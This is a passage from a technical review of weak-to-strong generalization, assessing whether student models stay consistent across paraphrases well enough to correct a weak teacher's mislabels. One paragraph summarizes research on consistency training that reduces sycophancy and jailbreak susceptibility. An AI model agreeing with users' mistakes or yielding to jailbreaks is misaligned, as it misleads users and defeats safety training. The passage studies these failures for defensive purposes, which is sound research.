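A student that also relies on the apology is like the copying student described earlier, which gives inconsistent answers on only about 1.8% of pairs but corrects none of the teacher's errors. A student that ignores apologies but mislabels a random 0.9% of the harmful replies has about the same γ, yet corrects 99% of the teacher's errors.

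The difference is where the flips occur. Random flips break a few links between neighbours throughout the data, so most of the mislabelled inputs still get the correct label. A cue that coincides with the teacher's errors breaks exactly the links between correctly labelled and mislabelled inputs, so correct labels can't spread to the mislabelled ones.

Training also affects the two kinds of flip differently. Random errors in the pseudolabels follow no pattern in the text, so a student can fit them only by memorising individual examples. A cue is a pattern, and a student that follows it in this example fits the pseudolabels perfectly. Training therefore favours a student learning the cue, though it may not do so in practice.

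The order of two replies can also act as such a cue. If the weak teacher is a judge that favours the second reply, as Claude 3 Haiku did, it will err mostly when the first reply is better. A student trained on its verdicts could learn the same preference.

An ordinary paraphrase test would probably miss the student's reliance on apologies, because most paraphrases leave the apology in place. To detect it, researchers have to suspect the cue and deliberately add or remove it. To test whether the order of two replies matters, they only need to swap the replies and count how often the student's preferred reply changes, instead of how often its label does.

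## Does fine-tuning make a model more consistent?

Most of the disagreement rates so far come from models that were not trained on the task, such as those Faghih and colleagues tested on reworded questions. A strong student is fine-tuned first, which could make it more or less consistent. The effect depends largely on the kind of training. Instruction tuning covers many tasks, whereas weak-to-strong students receive single-task fine-tuning, which uses labelled examples of one task. Consistency training explicitly rewards a model for giving the same answer to different wordings of an input.

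### Instruction tuning

Instruction-tuned models work best with instructions they have seen in training. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 graduate students write new instructions for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench. Across five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points lower with the new instructions than with instructions from the models' training data. The largest loss was on sorting texts into several categories, where Alpaca 7B's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%.

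The gap did not shrink as another model, Flan-T5, grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. On seven BIG-bench datasets, the largest Flan-T5 even did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one.

Sun and colleagues did not test the same models before tuning, so this does not show that instruction tuning made them less consistent. Part of the gap may also reflect the quality of the prompts. The students wrote separate instructions for each BIG-bench task, while the instructions from the training data were general.

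Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, compared LLaMA 7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different instruction dataset. On Elazar and colleagues' test of reworded facts, the original model's answers agreed 81.9% of the time. The tuned versions ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%, and six of the ten improved by more than the 1.4 points that Fierro and colleagues treat as noise.

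The models' internal representations also changed in a way that should help a student, because correction in the film-review example depended on a representation that places paraphrases close together. On two of three datasets, all ten tuned models separated paraphrases from sentences with different meanings more clearly than the original model did, and on the third, eight of the ten did.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) appears to contradict these results. Seven models chose among four options for the kind of causal relation, if any, that a sentence from a medical abstract expresses. The study compared the probabilities a model gave these options for different wordings of the same sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The divergence stayed below 0.15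 for models without instruction tuning but exceeded 0.5 for Qwen 7B and 1.0 for Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of the Pythia models.

But KL divergence does not measure how often a model's answer changes. If the probabilities of two options move from 52% and 48% to 48% and 52%, the most likely answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.003. If they move from 99% and 1% to 90% and 10%, the most likely answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.07.

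The Pythia models were right 23–25% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, and they gave all four options almost the same probability. This keeps the divergence low however often the answers change. Qwen was the most accurate model, at 33%, and usually gave its answer a probability above 95%, so any change of answer produced a large divergence. Its probabilities for different wordings had a correlation above 0.7, compared with less than 0.2 for each of the other models, which made it the most consistent of the seven by that measure. Because the other six models did no better than guessing, the results are a poor guide to how a student that has learned its task would behave.

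The only direct comparison of answers before and after instruction tuning therefore points to a small gain in consistency.

### Fine-tuning on one task

Fierro and colleagues also fine-tuned each of their models on four classification tasks and counted how often the model's label changed when they paraphrased the input. In SNLI and RTE, which are entailment tasks, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In MRPC it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in WiC whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The table compares the original LLaMA with the version first tuned on instructions from the Flan V2 dataset.

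| Task | Original LLaMA 7B: accuracy | Original LLaMA 7B: labels changed | Flan V2 version: accuracy | Flan V2 version: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.0% | 15.7% | 89.5% | 12.8% |
| RTE | 69.0% | 15.3% | 74.4% | 10.5% |
| MRPC | 77.0% | 20.3% | 81.9% | 9.9% |
| WiC | 64.7% | 10.0% | 67.7% | 9.3% |

Averaged over the four tasks, the original model changed its label 15.3% of the time. The ten instruction-tuned versions averaged 13.6%, so starting from an instruction-tuned model helped a little. The Flan V2 version was the most consistent, at 10.6%, but Flan V2 consists of existing labelled datasets rewritten as instructions and may have included some of these tasks. On WiC, nine of the ten tuned versions were less consistent than the original.

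All the rates in the table are far above 2.6%, the limit on γ for negative film reviews, though they would include any paraphrase that changed the correct label. The tasks also look harder than judging a review's sentiment, and the models made many errors on them.

In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) checked their paraphrases more thoroughly. Crowd workers approved each paraphrase as grammatical and similar in meaning. The researchers then removed the 4% of examples where the new wording could have changed the label, leaving 1,126 pairs.

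| Model | Accuracy on original wording | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| LSTM | 51.6% | 16.7% |
| BERT | 72.1% | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3, prompted | 80.9% | 10.1% |

The first four models were all trained on MNLI, a large entailment dataset. BERT and RoBERTa, which start from a pretrained language model, changed their labels slightly more than half as often as the other two, which had only pretrained word vectors. GPT-3 was not trained on the task, but its result differs from BERT's by only about seven pairs, so the table does not show that fine-tuning helps.

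Srikanth and colleagues similarly found, using human-written paraphrases of reasoning problems, that consistency increased dramatically with pretraining but not with fine-tuning. Sadanandan and Behzadan, however, found that targeted fine-tuning improved consistency more than scale did in models that answer questions about chest X-rays.

RoBERTa changed its label on 5.5% of the paraphrases when its original answer was right and on 20.9% when it was wrong. The correction theorem's proof needs consistency only on inputs that the student gets right, so 5.5% is the more relevant figure, and it is still about twice the limit of 2.6%. This doesn't show that the condition fails, because most examples have only one paraphrase, which is too few to tell whether the flips cluster on a few inputs. The rate might also be lower on data like RoBERTa's training data. RoBERTa was right on 93% of examples from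 MNLI, about nine points more than on the examples here.

Changing more of the text had a larger effect. RoBERTa's rate was almost 5 points higher when both sentences were new than when only one was. Paraphrasing a whole review changes many sentences at once, but a review is also more redundant than an entailment pair.

### Training on a single wording

Fine-tuning can make a model sensitive to paraphrase when the training data contain only one wording of each request. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted to control a simulated robot arm. Its training data contained only one phrasing of each of ten tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the original instructions and in 47.6% with paraphrases. Replacing words lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points, and restructuring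 the sentence lowered it by 48.

One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task. The loss was similar on the rest, so the paraphrases that changed the task do not explain it.

A student that classifies reviews is less exposed to this problem because it is trained on thousands of differently worded texts, but it could still memorise individual reviews word for word.

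In the same experiments, OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of OpenVLA, was consistent for a bad reason. Paraphrasing the instructions did not measurably reduce its performance on a set of tasks that involve fetching a named object. But when Li and colleagues named a different object, the model still fetched the original one 96% of the time. It could infer the task from the scene alone, so it hardly needed the instruction.

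### Shortcuts that survive paraphrasing

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the training labels but isn't the task itself. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gave a classic demonstration with HANS, a test for entailment classifiers. In the MNLI training data, a sentence made up entirely of words from another sentence usually follows from it. HANS includes pairs that break this pattern, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT did well on ordinary MNLI examples but labelled most of these pairs as entailment.

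This kind of error can be consistent across paraphrases. "The actor paid the doctor" paraphrases the first sentence and still contains every word of the second, so a classifier that relies on shared words will give the same wrong answer to both versions. If a paraphrase says instead that the doctor "received money from" the actor, fewer words overlap and the label may change. The measured flip rate therefore depends on whether the paraphrases happen to alter the cue, as with the apologies in chatbot replies.

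BERT is very weak by current standards, so its error rate on HANS does not predict that of current students. But more capable students can also learn shortcuts, especially from a weak teacher that uses them.

### A probe that failed on paraphrased questions

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a result that seems to tie the effects of fine-tuning to exact wording. The study fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A probe, a linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations, then learned to distinguish the two copies.

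The probe's AUC was almost exactly 1 for all five models. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random example from one copy above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance. On paraphrased versions of 106 questions, the AUC was only 0.52–0.59.

The probe distinguishes two models rather than two labels. It could fail on a paraphrase even if both models kept their answers, so these figures are not flip rates.

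The cause of the drop is also unclear. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and warns that the copies in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings. In a control experiment in the same study, a probe could also distinguish two copies fine-tuned on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of 0.99–1.00. Each round of fine-tuning evidently changes a model in its own detectable way, so a probe trained on one pair of copies might fail on another pair even with the original questions. Testing the new copies on the original wordings would have separated the effect of the new wording from that of the new copies, but the paper reports no such test.

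The probe's results on MMLU questions also make exact wording an unlikely explanation. Its AUC was above 0.99 for four of the models and 0.91 for the smallest. These questions differ far more from the training questions than a paraphrase does, so a probe that depended on exact wording should have failed on them too. The paraphrase result is therefore not good evidence that fine-tuned students are inconsistent.

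### Training that rewards consistency

A developer can add consistency to the training objective. Let x be an input with pseudolabel ỹ, let x′ be one of its neighbours, and let p(· | x) be the student's probabilities for the possible labels. A typical loss is

L = −log p(ỹ | x) + λ · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) )

The first term is the usual one and rewards the student for matching the pseudolabel. The second is the KL divergence between the student's predictions for the two wordings, weighted by λ. If the student gives a label 90% probability on the original review and 60% on the paraphrase, the divergence is 0.23.

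A simpler method is data augmentation, which adds the paraphrase to the training data with the original's label. This replaces the second term with −log p(ỹ | x′).

Sun and colleagues used a KL penalty to make models less sensitive to the wording of instructions. They had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from the training data, then trained a short sequence of artificial tokens placed before the prompt and left the model unchanged. They tested the result on the students' handwritten instructions, which were not used in training. On BIG-bench, Alpaca 7B's accuracy with these instructions rose from 42.9% to 46.6%, and the gap between its accuracy on familiar instructions and on these shrank from 4.7 to 1.3 points. For Flan-T5 3B, the gap shrank from 4.2 to 2.2 points. The same training without the penalty produced almost no gain, and updating all of the model's weights reduced accuracy.

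Li and colleagues found that augmentation was enough for their robot. They trained OpenVLA further on its original demonstrations, replacing the instructions with 210 paraphrases. They gave a control model the same amount of extra training with the original instructions. The table shows the success rates.

| | Original instructions | Paraphrases | Withheld phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
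| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The control shows that the improvement came from the varied wording, not the extra training. The phrasings withheld from every model used a different style, with polite requests and filler words. The largest remaining loss, about 7 points, was on instructions with typos and unusual capitalisation, which the training data also lacked. The model almost always failed when it received the instruction for another task, so it had not become consistent by ignoring its instructions.

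Adding a KL penalty to the augmentation produced no further measurable gain. This differs from Sun and colleagues' result, perhaps because augmentation had already removed nearly all the loss that a penalty could reduce.

Combining answers at test time was much less effective than training on paraphrases. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained model three paraphrases and executed the action closest to the other two, it succeeded in 53.2% of trials, which was not reliably better than with a single paraphrase.

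In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on such paraphrases of short factual questions. To test the fine-tuned model, they used four different models to write up to eight paraphrases of each question. The table gives the results on the dataset that supplied the training questions.

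| Author of the test paraphrases | Right on every wording, before | After | Right on some wordings but not all, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% | 16.9% | 32.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% | 18.3% | 36.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.3% | 18.7% | 34.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.8% | 19.1% | 29.9% | 16.8% |

The share of questions with mixed results also fell by about half when other models wrote the paraphrases, so Qwen3 had not merely adapted to the style of its training paraphrases. On a second dataset, PopQA, the share fell by roughly 30%. These drops are relative to Qwen3 before any fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from practice on this kind of question rather than from the varied wording.

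In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) put the consistency check in the model's reasoning instead of in the loss. Each training example instructs the model to restate the question, paraphrase it and verify that it would choose the same option for both wordings. Choi then measured accuracy on three wordings of each multiple-choice question and calculated the standard deviation of the three values. The table gives the average standard deviation over questions, converted from Choi's logarithmic score.

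| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Variation before | Variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 points | 20.1 points |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 points | 16.3 points |
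| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 points | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |

Variation fell in five of the six cases, and most for Llama. But Choi built the dataset from questions on which the same Llama model was inconsistent. Almost any change to a model would make it more consistent on questions selected this way, so some of Llama's improvement is probably an artifact. The improvements for Mistral and Qwen3 don't have this problem, and they are much smaller. Two models wrote both the training and the test paraphrases, so the experiment did not measure transfer to other kinds of paraphrase.

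A related method trains models to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's response to a prompt without a cue, then trained the model to give the same response when the cue was added. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo against one cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks and by an average of 37% for cues not used in training.

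Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this method on Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They also tried matching the model's internal activations instead of its responses. Both versions made the models less likely to agree with users' mistakes, but matching responses worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

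### What happens when the labels are wrong

The consistency penalty does not refer to the true label. It pulls the student's predictions for neighbouring inputs together, and the pseudolabels determine where they settle. Suppose the penalty is so strong that the student gives the correct label the same probability p on all n wordings of a review, and the teacher mislabelled k of them. With two possible labels, the remaining loss is

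−(n − k) log p − k log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 1 − k/n. The student therefore adopts whichever label is more common. If the teacher mislabelled 3 of 10 wordings, p is 0.7 and the student corrects all three errors. If the teacher mislabelled 7, p is 0.3 and the student gets all ten wrong, including the three that the teacher labelled correctly.

Augmentation carries an additional risk because it copies one pseudolabel to every paraphrase. If that label is wrong, all the paraphrases are mislabeled. The developer could instead have the teacher label each wording separately. If the teacher had a 30% chance of mislabeling each wording, independently of the others, the majority label over nine wordings would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

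However, a weak teacher's errors may be far from independent. For example, a teacher that labels every reply containing an apology as harmless will mislabel almost all paraphrases of a harmful reply that contains an apology. Labelling more paraphrases doesn't help in this case, and a consistency penalty reinforces the error.

Methods that use the model's own response as the target have the same weakness. If the response to the prompt without a cue is wrong, training teaches the model to repeat the mistake when the cue is present.

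In the entailment test by Verma and colleagues, RoBERTa was right on both wordings in 79% of pairs, wrong on both in 13%, and right on only one in 8%. Making it perfectly consistent without changing the pairs that already agree could produce any accuracy from 79% to 87%, depending on which answers it gives for the remaining 8%. The model is already consistent on the 13% it gets wrong, so the penalty does nothing to correct them.

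Yu and colleagues found that training on paraphrases can make a model's answers to a question consistently right or consistently wrong. As the share of questions with mixed results fell, the share that Qwen3 answered correctly in every wording rose. But the share it answered correctly in at least one wording also fell, by 3 to 6 points on the first dataset. That drop accounts for 21–37% of the net reduction in mixed questions there, so in a substantial minority of that reduction, the model became consistent by getting every wording wrong. Training on a weak teacher's labels would presumably make that minority larger.

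## Do students trained on weak labels meet the condition?

Literature searches found no study that measures how often a student trained on weak labels changes its prediction when the input is paraphrased. The fine-tuned classifiers with known flip rates all learned from correct labels. The evidence about weak-to-strong students is therefore indirect, and comes from how developers train them, one paper that tests them on altered text, and flip rates measured in other models.

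### The set-up of Burns and colleagues

Burns and colleagues turned 22 text classification datasets into choices between two equally common labels. They trained the weak teacher on half of each dataset with true labels. The teacher then labelled the other half for the student to train on. These labels are soft, so the student learns from the probability the teacher gives each label, not just which label it prefers.

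The researchers replaced the student's next-token prediction layer with a linear layer that has two outputs, and took the higher output as the label. This rules out false flips caused by random sampling or misread answers.

The set-up also removes any effect of option order. Burns and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into separate examples, each containing the question and one option, labelled "right" or "wrong". The student never gets a list of options, so it can't favour the first one or the letter A. To predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the student scored each reply separately, so their order could not matter either.

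However, paraphrases are not valid neighbours in every dataset. One of the 22, CoLA, labels sentences by whether they are grammatically acceptable, so a fluent paraphrase of an ungrammatical sentence has a different true label. Paraphrases are much better neighbours, in the theorem's sense, for sentiment and entailment tasks.

Training lasted at most two passes over the data, which limits how much a student can memorise individual texts. Burns and colleagues kept the version of the student that agreed best with the teacher on held-out examples. This early stopping rule can't distinguish learning the task from learning the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the highest true accuracy, which a developer without true labels cannot do, would have recovered about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap.

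Students can also go wrong without memorising labels, as the preference task shows. They saw each comparison only once, yet the accuracy of students much larger than their teachers often rose at first and then fell well before the end of that single pass. These students were probably learning patterns in the teachers' errors that carry over to new examples. A student that follows such a pattern is likely to change its label when a paraphrase breaks the pattern, and the guarantee depends on the student being consistent in those cases.

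Soft labels could have a similar effect. If the teacher gives a review a 55% probability of being positive, a student that matches this probability is also close to 50%, so a small change in wording can flip its label. Burns and colleagues also tested a loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they disagree with the teacher's. This may leave fewer predictions near 50%, but they did not measure how often rewording flips the label.

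### Filtering the weak labels

Newer methods often discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct, using the teacher's internal activations. The network learns from one dataset with true labels and then scores the teacher's answers on other datasets with the same input and output format. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

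The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks for the largest student in each of two model families. "Random weak labels" means the student trained on an unfiltered sample of the teacher's answers.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B and 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
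| Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

High student accuracy is not evidence that the student meets the consistency condition, because the unfiltered results show that a student can be far more accurate than its teacher without the guarantee. The OLMo2 teacher is wrong on more than half of the questions, and the theorem applies only to teachers that are wrong on less than half. The Qwen3 teacher is wrong on 47%, so the theorem allows a non-robust share ρ of at most about 0.03. The Qwen3 student still reached 86% accuracy, largely because it could already answer most of the questions before training.

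After filtering, about 98% of the retained labels were correct, so the teacher's error α on them is about 0.02. In the ideal case, the guarantee allows ρ to be as high as 0.48. But it also requires the student to agree with almost all the labels. If expansion is as strong as for negative film reviews (c = 0.85), even a perfectly consistent student can disagree with only about 3% of them. A student may meet this requirement, since the filter tends to retain easy questions, but the retained labels contain few errors for it to correct.

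The discarded questions matter more, because the guarantee treats them as unlabelled inputs. Under the separate bound for such inputs, at most about 2% of unlabelled negative film reviews could be non-robust. That limit would rise to about 14% if α and the student's disagreement were both 0.02 and expansion stayed the same. Expansion might change, though. A paraphrase of a question that is hard for the teacher is usually hard too, so the filter will often discard both wordings. The discarded questions would then have few labelled neighbours.

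A fixed format again makes consistency easier, since the student only has to handle variation in the question and its options. But these students see a list of options, which Burns and colleagues' students did not, so option order could affect them.

### Pythia students on altered text

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, come closest to a direct test. Their main experiments use Pythia models with 14 million parameters as teachers and 410 million as students, both with an added classification layer. They measured accuracy on two kinds of altered text:

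- **Style-transferred text** comes from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. The alterations change the style but keep the meaning, for example by replacing words with Shakespearean equivalents.
- **AdvGLUE++** covers six tasks, including sentiment, entailment and recognising duplicate questions. Five attack algorithms altered the texts, for example by adding typos or replacing words, to make models misclassify them.

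Pawelczyk and colleagues compared training with robustness methods applied to neither model, to the teacher only, and to both teacher and student. For style transfer, the method adds small random noise to the word vectors, and for AdvGLUE++, it includes adversarially altered texts in the training data. The researchers count robustness as transferred if, on altered text, the student is more accurate than its teacher and a strong model trained on true labels is more accurate than the student.

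| Robustness training | Style-transferred text | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Transferred | Transferred (teacher 71%) |
| Teacher only | Transferred (teacher 72%, student 75%) | Not transferred (teacher 78%) |
| Teacher and student | Transferred | Transferred |

Robustness to style changes transferred in all three regimes, but robustness to attacks did not transfer when only the teacher had robustness training. Students in that regime did better on attacked text than students whose teachers lacked that training, but not better than their own teacher. In the paper's conference version, Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) also emphasise the gains from training both models.

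The obvious explanation for the failure is that the teacher had been trained on attacked texts and the student had not. Another possible cause is that a more consistent teacher leaves fewer pairs in which the right label on one version could correct an error on the other. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results for AdvGLUE++ also depend on the teacher. With a 70-million-parameter teacher, students with 410 million and 1 billion parameters did not show the expected gain on attacked texts, even when both teacher and student had robustness training. With the smaller teacher, students with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed the gain.

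### Why accuracy on altered text is not a flip rate

These accuracies are a poor measure of how often the students changed their labels, because flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. If a student with two possible labels is right on 85% of the original texts and 75% of the altered ones, its flip rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

For the style-transferred text, even the lower limit is missing. Pawelczyk and colleagues removed the source sentences of the altered texts from their ordinary test data, so the two accuracies come from different sentences. The accuracy gap could partly reflect one set being harder than the other.

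The attacked texts are also a poor sample of neighbours. An attack algorithm searches for the rare change that fools a model, and the theorem gives rare neighbours little weight, so flip rates on AdvGLUE++ would probably overstate the inconsistency relevant to the theorem. Finally, robustness transfer compares the student only with its teacher, so a student can be more robust than a fragile teacher and still fail the condition.

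*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that students rarely recover as much of the performance gap when the teacher labels data unlike its own training data. This result has a similar limitation, because the shift affects the quality of the teacher's labels and the measure is again based on accuracy.

### Small improvements as indirect evidence

Accuracy can still provide some information about consistency. If expansion is strong, a student that corrects few of its teacher's errors must be inconsistent.

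On the style-transferred text, the teacher scored 72% and the student 75%. These scores are not enough to work out what share of the teacher's correct labels the student got wrong. If that share was 10%, the student corrected about 36% of the teacher's errors and, with c at 0.85, would have to be non-robust on at least 47% of the texts that the teacher labelled correctly. The minimum rises to 67% if the share was 5%, and falls to 7% if it was 20%.

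The Pythia student's accuracy is so close to its teacher's that it is unlikely to have both strong expansion and high consistency. But the calculation does not show that the student failed the condition. Nobody has measured expansion for this data, and if c were 0.4, a student that got 10% wrong could be perfectly consistent. The calculation also combines the two sentiment classes, which the theorem treats separately.

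The same applies to the preference task of Burns and colleagues, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. In such cases, at least one of the guarantee's two main assumptions probably fails, but we can't tell which from the results alone.

### Measured rates and the film-review tolerance

Lang and colleagues' guarantee for negative film reviews holds for ρ up to about 0.26. The rates measured by other researchers convert to rough limits on ρ at a tolerance η of 0.1.

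A split-set rate gives a loose upper limit on the share of non-robust inputs. An input with a flip rate above 10% has at least a 69% chance of changing outcome on at least one of 11 further random wordings. So if 14% of questions have mixed outcomes over 12 templates, at most about 20% can be non-robust (0.14 divided by 0.69). For GSM8K questions, which have 8.4 paraphrases on average, the chance is about 59%.

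| Model and test | Published rate | Possible ρ at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 12 templates, ARC-Challenge | 14% of questions with mixed outcomes | 0–20% |
| Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, 12 templates, six benchmarks | 27% with mixed outcomes | 0–39% |
| Gemma-2, 12 templates, GPQA Diamond | 48% with mixed outcomes | 0–70% |
| GPT-4.1, reworded GSM8K | 15% with mixed outcomes | 3–26% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, reworded GSM8K | 48% with mixed outcomes | 18–81% |
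| RoBERTa, reworded entailment pairs it first got right | 5.5% of labels changed | 0–55% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on four tasks | 15% of labels changed | 6–100% |

The first three rows use human grades from Hua and colleagues, and the GSM8K rows use data from Faghih and colleagues. The lower limits for GSM8K are the models' mismatch rates. The RoBERTa figure is from Verma and colleagues, and the LLaMA figure is from Fierro and colleagues. The limits for these two models follow from the average flip rate alone.

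None of the lower limits exceeds 26%, so all of these models could meet the film-review tolerance. Only two upper limits are low enough to suggest that a model does meet it, and both are uncertain. The ARC-Challenge limit is based on seven of 50 questions, so sampling error could easily move it above 26%. The GPT-4.1 limit would rise to about 44% under the higher split-set rate that another breakdown in the same study implies.

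The comparison is only a plausibility check. None of these models learned from weak labels, the tests used other tasks, and some tests made changes that do not occur when a student's format is fixed. The entailment classifiers are the most similar to a weak-to-strong student, but their flip rates give the widest ranges for ρ.

The tolerance would also differ for other teachers and neighbourhoods. For a teacher that errs on 28% of inputs, as the Pythia teacher did on style-transferred text, the best possible limit on ρ is 0.22. If expansion weakens with η as it does in the simple model above, the best compromise is η = 0.025, which limits ρ to 0.20. At that stricter η, the ARC-Challenge rate is compatible with a ρ of up to 0.58.

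### How plausible is the condition?

A large student is probably fairly consistent on an easy task, because it chooses between two labels, always receives the same format, and often reads a text with several clues to the right answer. The theorem also allows some flips. Its proof requires consistency where the student is right, and RoBERTa flipped only about a quarter as often there.

Verma and colleagues found that models changed their predictions about equally often on entailed and non-entailed pairs. This is mildly reassuring because the theorem applies to each true class separately. However, their models learned from correct labels. A weak teacher can be much worse on one class than the other, as the keyword rule was on positive reviews, and the student might inherit this imbalance.

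Larger students are probably also more likely to meet the condition. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had the capacity to copy them. This suggests that the models' prior knowledge of a task makes the teacher's mistakes harder to learn. The result makes the theorem's worst case, a student that copies its teacher exactly, less likely, though it does not measure consistency.

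The case against the condition depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's internal representations of science questions. The weak teachers could use only some of the features available to the students, so the students could reproduce every teacher error. These students hardly improved on their teachers. The students improved substantially when the researchers replaced the teachers' labels with true labels, some of them flipped at random to match the teachers' overall accuracy.

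Random label errors are therefore a fairly mild problem, at least with enough data. But real teachers' errors usually follow patterns. As in the apologies example, a student that learns such a pattern can have a low average flip rate and still correct none of the errors.

A ρ below a quarter at η = 0.1 is plausible for a strong student on an easy classification task. The available rates give much less support for the stricter tolerance that realistic expansion may require, and they provide no information about the pairs where the teacher's labels differ.

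A preliminary experiment by Burns and colleagues could have provided some evidence on whether students meet the condition. They had the student models rephrase the inputs and added a loss that rewarded the same prediction for both wordings. This did not improve the students on a selected set of datasets. Perhaps the students were already consistent, or the loss made them consistently wrong about as often as consistently right. Burns and colleagues also did not fully tune the method. The paper does not report how often predictions differed between the two wordings for students trained without this loss, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

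## Can weak labels be corrected when the condition fails?

Given the theorem's other assumptions, the consistency condition is sufficient for correction, but it may not be necessary. A student that violates it may still improve on its teacher, though the theorem no longer guarantees this. Lang and colleagues make this point about the strictest version of the condition, where η is zero, because students correct their teachers in practice without adversarial training. Correction may still require the weaker, average-case version, since these students may keep their labels on most paraphrases.

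### A student with independent errors

Correction can also happen without the average-case version, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two labels, every review has many equally common wordings, and the teacher mislabels 30% of inputs. The student mislabels each wording with probability 15%, independently of the teacher's label and of its own answers to other wordings.

About 15% of a wording's neighbours get a different label when this student is right on that wording, and about 85% do when it is wrong. Both rates exceed a tolerance of 0.1, so every input fails and ρ is 100%, while γ is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 25.5%. The theorem does not apply to this student, yet the student's error is half the teacher's, and it corrects 85% of the teacher's errors.

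At the stricter tolerance of 0.025, even a student that errs on only 5% of wordings would have a ρ of 100%.

Real students are unlikely to behave quite like this, because a model's errors tend to cluster on difficult inputs. In the entailment test by Verma and colleagues, RoBERTa was wrong on both wordings in 13% of pairs and on exactly one in 8%. If its errors on the two wordings had been independent, the same accuracy would have produced figures of about 3% and 28%. But correction in the example depends only on the student's errors being independent of the teacher's, so the student's errors could cluster without removing the gain.

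The example also shows that a researcher who sees the error fall from 30% to 15% can't conclude that the student is consistent. Correction would be strong evidence for the condition only if it were rare when the condition fails, but several theories derive correction without any assumption about neighbours.

If an accurate student is consistent, its consistency did not necessarily cause the correction, because it may be partly a by-product of accuracy. Two wordings with the same true label can get different labels only if the student labels at least one of them wrongly. With two possible labels, a student with an error rate of 5% can therefore disagree with itself on at most 9.5% of pairs of wordings.

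### Improvement from misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the student's improvement geometrically. They study regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a rating, and the loss is the mean squared error. The student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and learns a simple function on top of it. Its "misfit" is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's labels after training. The theorem states that

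student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

This requires three assumptions. The functions available to the student must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. The true function must be in the set, and training must find the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's labels.

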